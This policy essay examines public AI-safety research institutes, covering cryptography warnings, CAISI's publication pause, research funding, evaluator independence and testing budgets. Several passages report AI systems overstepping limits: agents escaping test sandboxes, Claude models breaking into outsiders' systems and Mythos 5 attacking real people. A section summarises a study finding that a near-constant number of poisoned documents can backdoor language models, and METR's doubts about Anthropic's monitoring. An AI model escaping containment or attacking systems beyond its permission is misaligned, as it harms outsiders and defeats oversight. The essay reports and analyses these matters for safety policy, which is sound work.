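Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that by Wednesday the NCSC had advised them to keep to their existing timetables. NIST's *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, dated 3 December, confirmed that the agency had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Because Anthropic had published the work, outsiders could check it too. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*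 that the attack did not break NIST's standards, though it expected the attack to improve.

The NSA then warned on Wednesday that AI companies had told it of new discoveries that weakened "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but gave no details. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, this left it unclear whether the NSA meant Anthropic's paper. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the warning did not refer to that paper.

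| | Anthropic's published research | The undisclosed discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What it affects | Mathematics behind the replacement methods | Some methods in use today |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the expertise | Only people with access to the secret details |
| Official advice | Keep switching on the existing timetable | Sensitive US networks should switch faster |

An organization that mixed up the two discoveries could have done the wrong thing, because a flaw in the replacement methods would be a reason to delay the switch, while a flaw in the current ones is a reason to hurry. The NSA could have prevented a day of uncertainty by stating that its warning was unrelated to Anthropic's paper, which would have revealed very little.

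Whitehouse would not name the affected methods or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA. Whitehouse said that the discovery was new and valid, that there was no immediate threat, and that criminals were unlikely to be able to use it. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that Burnham's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

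The discoveries changed American advice more than British advice. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The NCSC also called for "urgent action" but kept its existing timetable. Organizations were already supposed to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, so those on schedule had nothing new to do. Whitehouse was addressing organizations that treated the dates as optional, perhaps because they doubted that a powerful quantum computer would ever exist.

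The agencies in both countries could respond within days because they already had a plan and only had to decide whether to speed it up. Officials had no such plan for a model like Mythos Preview, and the order they eventually produced still gave agencies two months to design a process. Both agencies expected more surprises. The British agency, NCSC, warned in *Cryptographic agility* (2026), published the same Thursday, that cryptography was developing faster than usual and that organizations' plans had to keep up.

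### What did CAISI stop publishing?

The NCSC at least told the public that a secret discovery existed. With CAISI's tests, outsiders often don't know that much.

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the June order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

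CAISI nevertheless published two assessments in July. CAISI (2026), released on 17 July, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the general abilities of GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. The joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July.

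The pause most likely applied only to reviews of American models. Both July reports were about Chinese open-weight models, and CAISI was supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate" under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. CAISI had also published reports on Chinese models before the pause. One put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Officials may instead have approved the July reports as exceptions. Nobody has published the instruction, so outsiders can't be sure.

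Even the July reports became less specific about American models. The GLM-5.2 summary compares that model with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 by name. In the text of the Kimi K3 report six days later, UK AISI and CAISI refer only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", so a reader can't tell which ones averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones.

Members of both parties in Congress objected. In a letter at the end of June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, sent the Commerce Department a list of questions. Khanna (2026) asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, and why its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan had specifically asked for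 those results.

Rozen of Reuters found that in May the Commerce Department had also taken down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, less than a week after posting it. The center released its draft guidance on uplift in November, so ABC News's report earlier that month that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. But guidance explains how to run a test, not what the center found when it tested a particular model.

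### How much should stay secret?

Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers do the same, and publishing a jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it. Foreign governments could learn which dangerous abilities American testers have missed. Companies may also show testers more if they know embarrassing results will stay private.

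The June order goes much further than protecting such details. It classifies the tests of hacking ability and lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In principle, a company could therefore submit a model for review and not receive the full results.

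Secrecy also hides mistakes. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, and because METR published them all, readers could see that none was reliable. An official who received only one of those figures in a classified briefing might have trusted it. Experts with security clearances can review secret work, but there are fewer of them, and many work for the same agencies that produced it.

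An unpublished finding is also useless to most of the people who could act on it. A hospital can't use it to decide how urgently to improve its defenses, and a business can't use it to choose a model. Budd's letter cites CAISI's published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses avoid unsafe products. The case for publishing also applies to research on American models, which far more American businesses use.

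Publishing only the reports on Chinese models could also lead anyone who relies on CAISI to conclude that weak safeguards are mainly a Chinese problem. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop hacking, but AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested up to December 2025, including American ones.

Critics quoted by ABC News also fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, now that the center's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the public could not detect it if it did. That alone makes the center's reassurances less credible. Others told ABC News that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money.

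AISI's record is the best reason to doubt that the secrecy needs to be so broad. In October 2026 it described in detail the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to attack a real person, and in November it published the success rates, times and methods of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest hacking test. It left out the information an attacker would need. If Britain can publish such results about American models, a ban on similar American reports protects very little.

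The administration has been equally reluctant to explain how its reviews work. After a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, it reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project over documents about the testing framework. It later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The secrecy may also weaken the reviews. Semafor reports industry concerns that companies will decline to take part if they haven't seen the framework.

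More limited secrecy would still protect most of what needs protecting. The American center could publish a list of the models it has tested, a summary of each result once the model is on sale, and its method in enough detail for other experts to criticize it. It could withhold the test questions, the working attacks and any flaw that a developer hasn't yet fixed. For findings that must stay classified, Congress could appoint a few reviewers from outside the testing agencies, with security clearances, to report publicly on whether the work was sound.

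## What can public research do that companies and private evaluators do not?

Public research is most useful on problems that all developers share, because no single company has much reason to pay to solve them. Governments can also contribute secret knowledge and publish findings that a company would rather withhold, although governments withhold some findings too. Companies still know their own models best, and one private evaluator, METR, now has staff working inside Anthropic.

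### Knowledge that everyone can use

Published research on AI risk is what economists call a public good, because people can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. Once someone shows how to protect a model, every developer can copy the method.

Society gains from a study if the harm it prevents is worth more than the study costs. A company that pays for the study gains only if its own share of that benefit exceeds the cost. If the company keeps 5% of the benefit, it will turn down any study whose benefit to society is less than 20 times its cost.

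Competition adds to the problem. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would do them too much harm. Benton saw this from inside the company but was explaining a resignation, so the account is hardly neutral.

Yet leading companies do pay for research of this kind and give it away. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from training data. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and preserved its useful abilities. Companies also benefit from such work, since a disaster at one of them could bring new rules for all. Charities can pay for public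 goods too, as they did for part of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

The economic argument shows that companies probably do less of this research than would be worthwhile, not that they neglect it. The shortfall varies by topic. A company has good reason to look for jailbreaks in its own product, but little reason to study how AI might disrupt a power grid or how to protect open-weight models that it doesn't make. Public money is likely to add more on the last two topics.

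### Publishing bad news

A company that publishes a flaw in its own model may lose customers or help a competitor. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because the information could speed up other developers. That may be true, but readers cannot check it.

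On the other hand, Anthropic has often published bad news about itself. It released its own analysis of Mythos 5's attacks on real people alongside AISI's. It had earlier disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and described a much wider search for others. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found no other incidents of similar severity. No outside institute has the records to run such a search, although relying on Claude to check Claude's behavior is an obvious weakness.

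The fourth incident also shows that outside scrutiny can expose gaps in a company's own checks even before the reviewers start work. The incident dated from January, but Anthropic's original search of some 141,000 transcripts missed it. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's review.

This is a good argument for outside researchers who can publish without a company's permission, but it doesn't show that they have to work for a government. CAISI's apparent silence about American models suggests that officials can be as reluctant to publish as companies are.

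### Secret knowledge and fair comparisons

Only governments can supply secret knowledge about nuclear weapons, but they can do so without running a large research program. In August 2025, Anthropic described a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons that it had built using a list of warning signs from experts at the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Most other work on AI risk, including research on persuasion and poisoned training data, requires no secret knowledge. The need for secret knowledge therefore justifies employing experts with security clearances, but not most public spending on AI risk research.

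Comparing rival companies' models requires a tester that the companies trust. OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic a version of its best model with the safeguards removed, and customers would have reason to doubt any ranking Anthropic produced. AISI can run the same hacking test on both companies' models and has no product to sell.

A nonprofit can also study several competing companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their operators. Governments, too, are not neutral in every comparison. The US center has no obvious reason to favor one American company over another, but it works for a government that wants American models to beat Chinese ones, so other researchers should be able to repeat its tests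 of Chinese models.

### Grants for outside researchers

Governments also pay universities, nonprofits and companies to study AI risk. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, with grants of up to £1 million. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, from a £27 million fund (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). If those projects received the whole fund, the average grant would be £450,000, but the money was also meant to support a second round.

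Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers, along with public bodies in Canada and Australia and charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the companies' pledges to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. Paying into a shared fund gives a company less influence than hiring researchers directly, but AISI might still hesitate to support a project that could embarrass one of its backers.

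In February the government expected to open a second round later that year, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar program was "unlikely" in 2026. AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. The first projects were less than a year old in December 2026, so it is too early to judge the program by its results.

A smaller grant program funds research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other important systems come to rely on AI. AISI announced the first 20 grants in April 2025. They were worth up to £200,000 each and about £4 million in total, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). AISI planned later rounds with larger grants.

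Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky, ambitious science, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024. The £59 million program aimed to prove mathematically that an AI system would stay within agreed limits. Engineers would first write a mathematical description of, say, an electricity grid and the failures it must avoid. The AI would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the chance of such a failure was below a set level. A simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. But a proof can cover only the dangers in the mathematical description, so the engineers would still have to think of every danger.

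Other governments have spent money in different ways:

- In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, which works largely by funding researchers elsewhere.
- In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical work on AI safety, mainly to help the AI Office enforce the AI Act.
- In October 2023 the US National Science Foundation and two philanthropic funders announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe AI systems. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for a program, led by the defense research agency DARPA, on understanding and controlling AI models, but the plan itself provided no money.

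These sums aren't directly comparable, because the Canadian money also pays for an institute and the European money buys services for a regulator.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, where almost anyone can publish, so an attacker could plant documents that create a backdoor in a model. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

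*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and elsewhere. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. The same pattern held when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much less data.

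Larger datasets therefore provide less protection than researchers had thought, and they make the poison harder to find. Suppose a dataset of N documents contains k poisoned ones, and a defender checks a random sample of m. The chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − e^(−mk/N)

The largest dataset in the study was about 43 times the size of the smallest. If k stays the same and documents are of similar length, a check with a 95% chance of success on the smallest dataset would have about a 7% chance on the largest. Finding one bad document also leaves the others in place. Developers would do better to screen all of their data automatically, keep records of where it came from, and test the finished model for hidden behavior.

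The largest model in the study was far smaller than a frontier model, so the pattern might change in larger models. The researchers call for more work on defenses.

The economic argument favors this kind of research, since every developer that trains on internet text can use the result. Anthropic's involvement complicates the argument, because it shows that a company will help reveal a weakness in its own technology. But this weakness affects the whole industry, so publishing it didn't put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

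### Biology models trained without viruses

Some AI models work with proteins instead of text. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same models could help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the models' weights. Some developers therefore leave viral data out of the training set.

In 2025 AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering a language model's training data could resist later tampering more than ten times as well as protections added after training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, describes filtering as one of the most durable defenses available for open-weight models. It also recommends combining filtering with other protections, partly because a user can give a filtered model the missing information while using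 it.

The October 2026 study by AISI and several research institutions had a less encouraging result for biology. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others on versions with different groups of viral proteins removed. They then compared the models on three tasks, including filling in missing parts of a protein and predicting the effects of mutations.

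Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The difference grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered version at predicting viral mutations, compared with 99% for other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

But further training on the missing data restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models. For models like the ones tested, filtering mainly helps against people who lack the data or the skill to retrain them.

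Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once and used one family of models. They also measured general ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

They suggest that governments and developers may need to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. One result supports controlling the data. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the data, the models did worse mainly on those families and did not learn the missing ability from the others. Restricting data on a few dangerous families might therefore work without harming most research, but much of the relevant data is already public.

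Controls on models also have a weakness, because an AI coding agent might be able to rebuild a restricted tool from the paper that describes it. AISI published a separate study of this on the same day.

Researchers outside government have also found problems with filtering. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes work by Scale AI, Princeton and others that found the safeguard fragile. AISI's study adds a comparison of matched models trained with and without the viral data, which shows how much the filter achieved and how much of that retraining undid. Training these models took a lot of computing power and produced nothing to sell. The researchers used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol.

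### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR is the best comparison with government testers because it does similar work without public powers. In October 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that covers the risk that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its controls would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

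Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

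That is much less reassuring than simple agreement. If the models are safe because they can't do enough damage, they will become less safe as they become more capable, and the review gives little reason to expect Anthropic's methods to detect when this happens.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the danger of AI taking over research and development. The table compares the three reviews.

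| METR's review | What METR saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research (report of February 2026) | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| Misalignment (October 2026) | The internal version of the August report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Automated research (November 2026) | The internal August report and extensive non-public data | The risk was low, but the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

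METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the verdict on the February report. The evaluators had much better access by the time of the November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced in mid-October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

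In October Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. In November METR saw far more, but it could not publish most of the evidence behind its assessment of Anthropic's research. It had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

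### Who can afford to be critical?

METR's critics doubt that it can be independent of a company that controls its access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges notes that financial auditors would have to step aside over some relationships of this kind.

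METR's published findings are the best evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured it. METR rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and severely criticized the August one. But its independence hasn't yet faced the hardest test, because it agreed both times in the autumn that the overall risk was low. Anthropic would have much more reason to end the arrangement if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use. AISI also depends on access that companies can withdraw, though a company might find it more awkward to shut out a government.

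Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. METR is funded mainly by donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that discouraged customers could hurt both companies.

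Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Governments could charge all large developers a fee and let an independent body choose the evaluators. Britain's financial regulator already gets its money from fees on the firms it supervises, and those firms cannot stop paying if they dislike its findings.

People also move between the companies and the organizations that test them. AISI had recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind by early 2024, and Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October, Rishi Sunak, who had created AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and promised to give his pay to charity.

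Much of the movement of staff between AI companies and public institutes is useful. Few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, and an institute that refused to hire from industry would struggle to understand what it was testing. Officials leaving for industry are a bigger worry, because an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to be gentle with it. Governments could require a waiting period before officials join a developer whose models they have tested. But a long ban would deter some of the people the institutes most need.

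Government researchers also answer to politicians. Ministers dropped bias and freedom of speech from AISI's remit, and the Trump administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing some of its reviews. An elected government can reasonably decide which risks its researchers study with public money, but letting the same politicians decide which results the public sees is much harder to justify, especially when they also want to promote the industry.

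Grants offer some protection, because a minister can't easily suppress the work of 60 research teams in eight countries. An institute's own findings would need a stronger guarantee. Ministers could choose the subjects and let the institute's director decide what to publish and when, with narrow exceptions for security. Britain already does something similar with official statistics, where statisticians, not ministers, decide when to release the figures.

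## Can publicly funded research keep pace with industry?

Publicly funded research can't match the AI industry's spending, but it doesn't need to, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Institutes that get early access can usually test the leading models in time for the results to matter. They have a weaker record of understanding dangers before harm occurs. Researchers have often spotted a danger early but been slower to measure it or act on it.

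### Budgets, staff and computers

The British technology department's research plans include £240 million for AISI over the four years to March 2030, according to its annual accounts (DSIT, 2026). That is an average of £60 million, or about $80 million, a year. Another department may end up managing the money, because the Burnham government is reorganizing its departments and Computer Weekly reports that AISI will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

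CAISI gets about an eighth as much, according to ABC News. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That figure understates American public spending on the subject. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress also told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and agencies such as the NSA do their own testing.

NIST has requested $28.0 million for the center in 2027, up from $11.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million.

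| | Money | Staff | Pay | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About £60 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 advertisements for technical jobs | Shares public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI |
| CAISSI | $10–11 million a year | No permanent director; two teams not hiring | Usually capped at just under $200,000 | Not listed separately in NIST's budget update |
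| European AI Office | €9.08 million for outside technical work in 2025, besides its own running costs | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists | EU civil service scales | – |
| Large technology companies | Up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 (four companies) | – | Over $300,000 in Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for researchers | Much of the capital spending |

The European figures are hard to compare with the others because the AI Office is part of a large regulator, and only some of its staff work on dangerous models.

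The figure for companies comes from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These four companies alone would spend the equivalent of AISI's annual budget in less than an hour.

That comparison overstates the gap's importance. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and equipment, mostly to serve customers, and a tester has no reason to match it. At the median cost of $168 per run, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test, would have cost about $2,000. Designing and securing the test took five months, so AISI probably spends much more on skilled people than on running models.

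A fairer comparison would be between public budgets and what developers spend on studying risk, but developers rarely publish that figure. Some indication comes from Anthropic and Accenture's pledge to invest at least $1 billion each in embedded evaluation. Over five years, that is at least $200 million a year each, or two and a half times AISI's annual budget. The pledge is a plan and covers only one kind of work, but it suggests that the gap in risk research is far smaller than the gap in total spending.

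AISI has been able to hire despite paying less than companies do. It reported just over 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024, and had more than 100 technical staff by the time of the 2026 accounts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. These headcounts don't show how many people left, or whether AISI loses its most experienced researchers.

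The American center has had more trouble. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the center. According to a NIST jobs page updated on 30 September, neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the team that manages agreements with developers was hiring.

NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions by early 2026, according to CyberScoop. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, almost a quarter of its staff, so the center has fewer colleagues to ask for help.

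### How old is a finding when it comes out?

Suppose the best models' ability doubles every d months and a finding takes L months to publish. By the time it comes out, the best models are ahead of the published figure by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If d is 4 and L is 6, the factor is about 2.8. A report that the best model can complete a two-hour task would appear when the best model could already complete a task of almost six hours.

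The table applies the formula to real dates, using AISI's estimate that models' time horizon in hacking doubles every 4.7 months.

| Evidence | Model available | Result published | Delay | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | By 20 April 2026 | Under 3 weeks | At most 1.1 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 17 to 46 days | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| AISI on Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | By 23 October 2026 | Up to 52 days | At most 1.3 |
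| Biology trial by Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | February 2026 | About 8 months | 3.3 |

The delay is a minor problem for tests that need only a model and a computer. The biology trial took much longer because participants had to spend eight weeks in a laboratory before anyone could analyze the results. The factor for that trial is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how quickly models are becoming more useful to beginners in a laboratory.

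Lack of access probably caused most of the delay for Mythos 5.1, since AISI published its results within 12 days of the Telegraph reporting that the institute had access again.

The formula describes how far the best models have advanced, so an older result can still be right for the model that was tested. Developers and ministers also often hear about a finding before the public does. But published findings still become outdated. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, so someone relying on it in early December 2026 would be behind by a factor of about seven. AISI has published many newer results since, so this mainly shows the risk of relying on annual reports.

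Even a late result can be useful. If open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, a result published two months after a closed model's release gives defenders two to five months before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

AISI often gets models before their release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations to have early access to Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in September it did not get early access to four models.

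Even a timely test may not prevent harm. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that AISI's work before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief. Her example doesn't show that AISI had tested Grok for this, but faster testing would not have given AISI the power to block the feature.

### Seeing dangers before they cause harm

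Publicly funded researchers identified several dangers early. In 2024 AISI paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work. In spring 2025 AISI released RepliBench, its tests of self-replication. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which it called the first systematic test of whether agents can break out of the isolated environments meant to contain them.

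Within months, agents escaped from tests at AI companies, and AISI's own agents used their internet access to target real people. Public research had shown what could go wrong, but testers hadn't yet changed how they worked.

Measurement has been even slower. The models in the biology trial are now more than a year old. AISI has measured how common it is for people to rely emotionally on chatbots, but not whether this harms them.

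Hacking is a better example of testing giving useful warning. AISI confirmed Mythos Preview's abilities in April 2026, and the NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so organizations had about five months to prepare. However, attackers were also using cheap open models, which tests of the best closed models don't measure directly. Beaumont reports that AISI had also run exercises in 2025 to help the government and its security partners plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis.

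### Faster research inside the companies

Companies use models internally before releasing them, which lengthens the delay. If this adds three months to a one-month delay, the factor in the formula rises from about 1.2 to 1.8.

Those models can also speed up the research that produces their successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so the results depended more on the model's judgment than on its programming. The study compared each model with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

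The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to make the same progress. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This doesn't make AI research as a whole 2.3 times faster. If experiments make up half of a project's cost and nothing else changes, running them with 43% as much computing would cut the total cost by 28%. But if the doubling continues, the savings on experiments will soon be so large that the other parts of research will limit its speed.

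Public researchers can also buy access to Opus 5.5. Companies still benefit more, because better judgment about experiments is worth more to those who can run more of them, and because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Some public work also can't go much faster. A trial with human participants still takes weeks in a laboratory, and NIST still gives the public 90 days to comment on a draft.

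If AI-assisted research shortened the doubling time from 4.7 months to 3, a finding published after a six-month delay would be out of date by a factor of 4 instead of 2.4.

Faster progress also makes tests obsolete sooner. During the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy, the best models' time horizon would have roughly doubled at the measured rate. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved Zero Energy on every attempt, so researchers can no longer use the range to tell whether a later model is better at hacking. Designers can write tests for more capable models, and a test that no model passes for its first six months would be worth having. Such a test is hard to design, though, because people have to work out in advance what a more capable attacker would try.

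### Cheaper tests, shared tools and borrowed experts

Testing is getting cheaper in some ways. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy typically cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's. Testers may spend the savings on longer tasks and bigger token budgets, so total costs won't necessarily fall.

Automation, such as tools that stop a test early or search transcripts, saves staff time and money. NIST's new evaluation platform, described by Kelley, offers another saving because it can use the same private data to grade many models. People still have to check the automated graders and build new tests.

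Shared tools save each institute from having to build its own. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods around Inspect, its testing software. The guide explains how to write tests, isolate agents, control access to developers' models, give researchers a secure place to work, and run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. AISI says teams usually develop much of this from scratch. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself, so the institute also benefits from work it didn't pay for.

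This probably helps smaller countries most. But a fault in a widely used tool could distort several governments' results in the same way, so institutes should occasionally repeat important tests with different software.

Institutes can also borrow staff. According to NIST, the American center's TRAINS Taskforce, which brings in specialists in subjects such as nuclear security and biology, had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites guest researchers and nonprofit partners, and NIST says the center has signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. Borrowing staff provides rare expertise quickly, but the lender can recall them, and a researcher on loan from a developer would have a conflict of interest.

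Concentrating on the leading models helps too. AISI had tested just over 30 models by the end of 2025, which is manageable for an institute of its size. But with this focus, the institute may overlook a weaker general model with poor safeguards, or a specialized biology model that is dangerous in a narrower way.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would narrow the work further, arguing that AISI should avoid overstretching its technical staff and should not become a research funder. Giving up grants would free some staff time, but grants let AISI draw on researchers it could not hire, and choosing a project takes staff less time than carrying it out. Cutting the grants seems a poor way to save effort unless another public body takes them over.

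### Would more money and better pay help?

Several proposals would increase CAISI's budget. The House bill to establish the center in law would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. That is less than the $28.0 million NIST requested. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supports a higher figure, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

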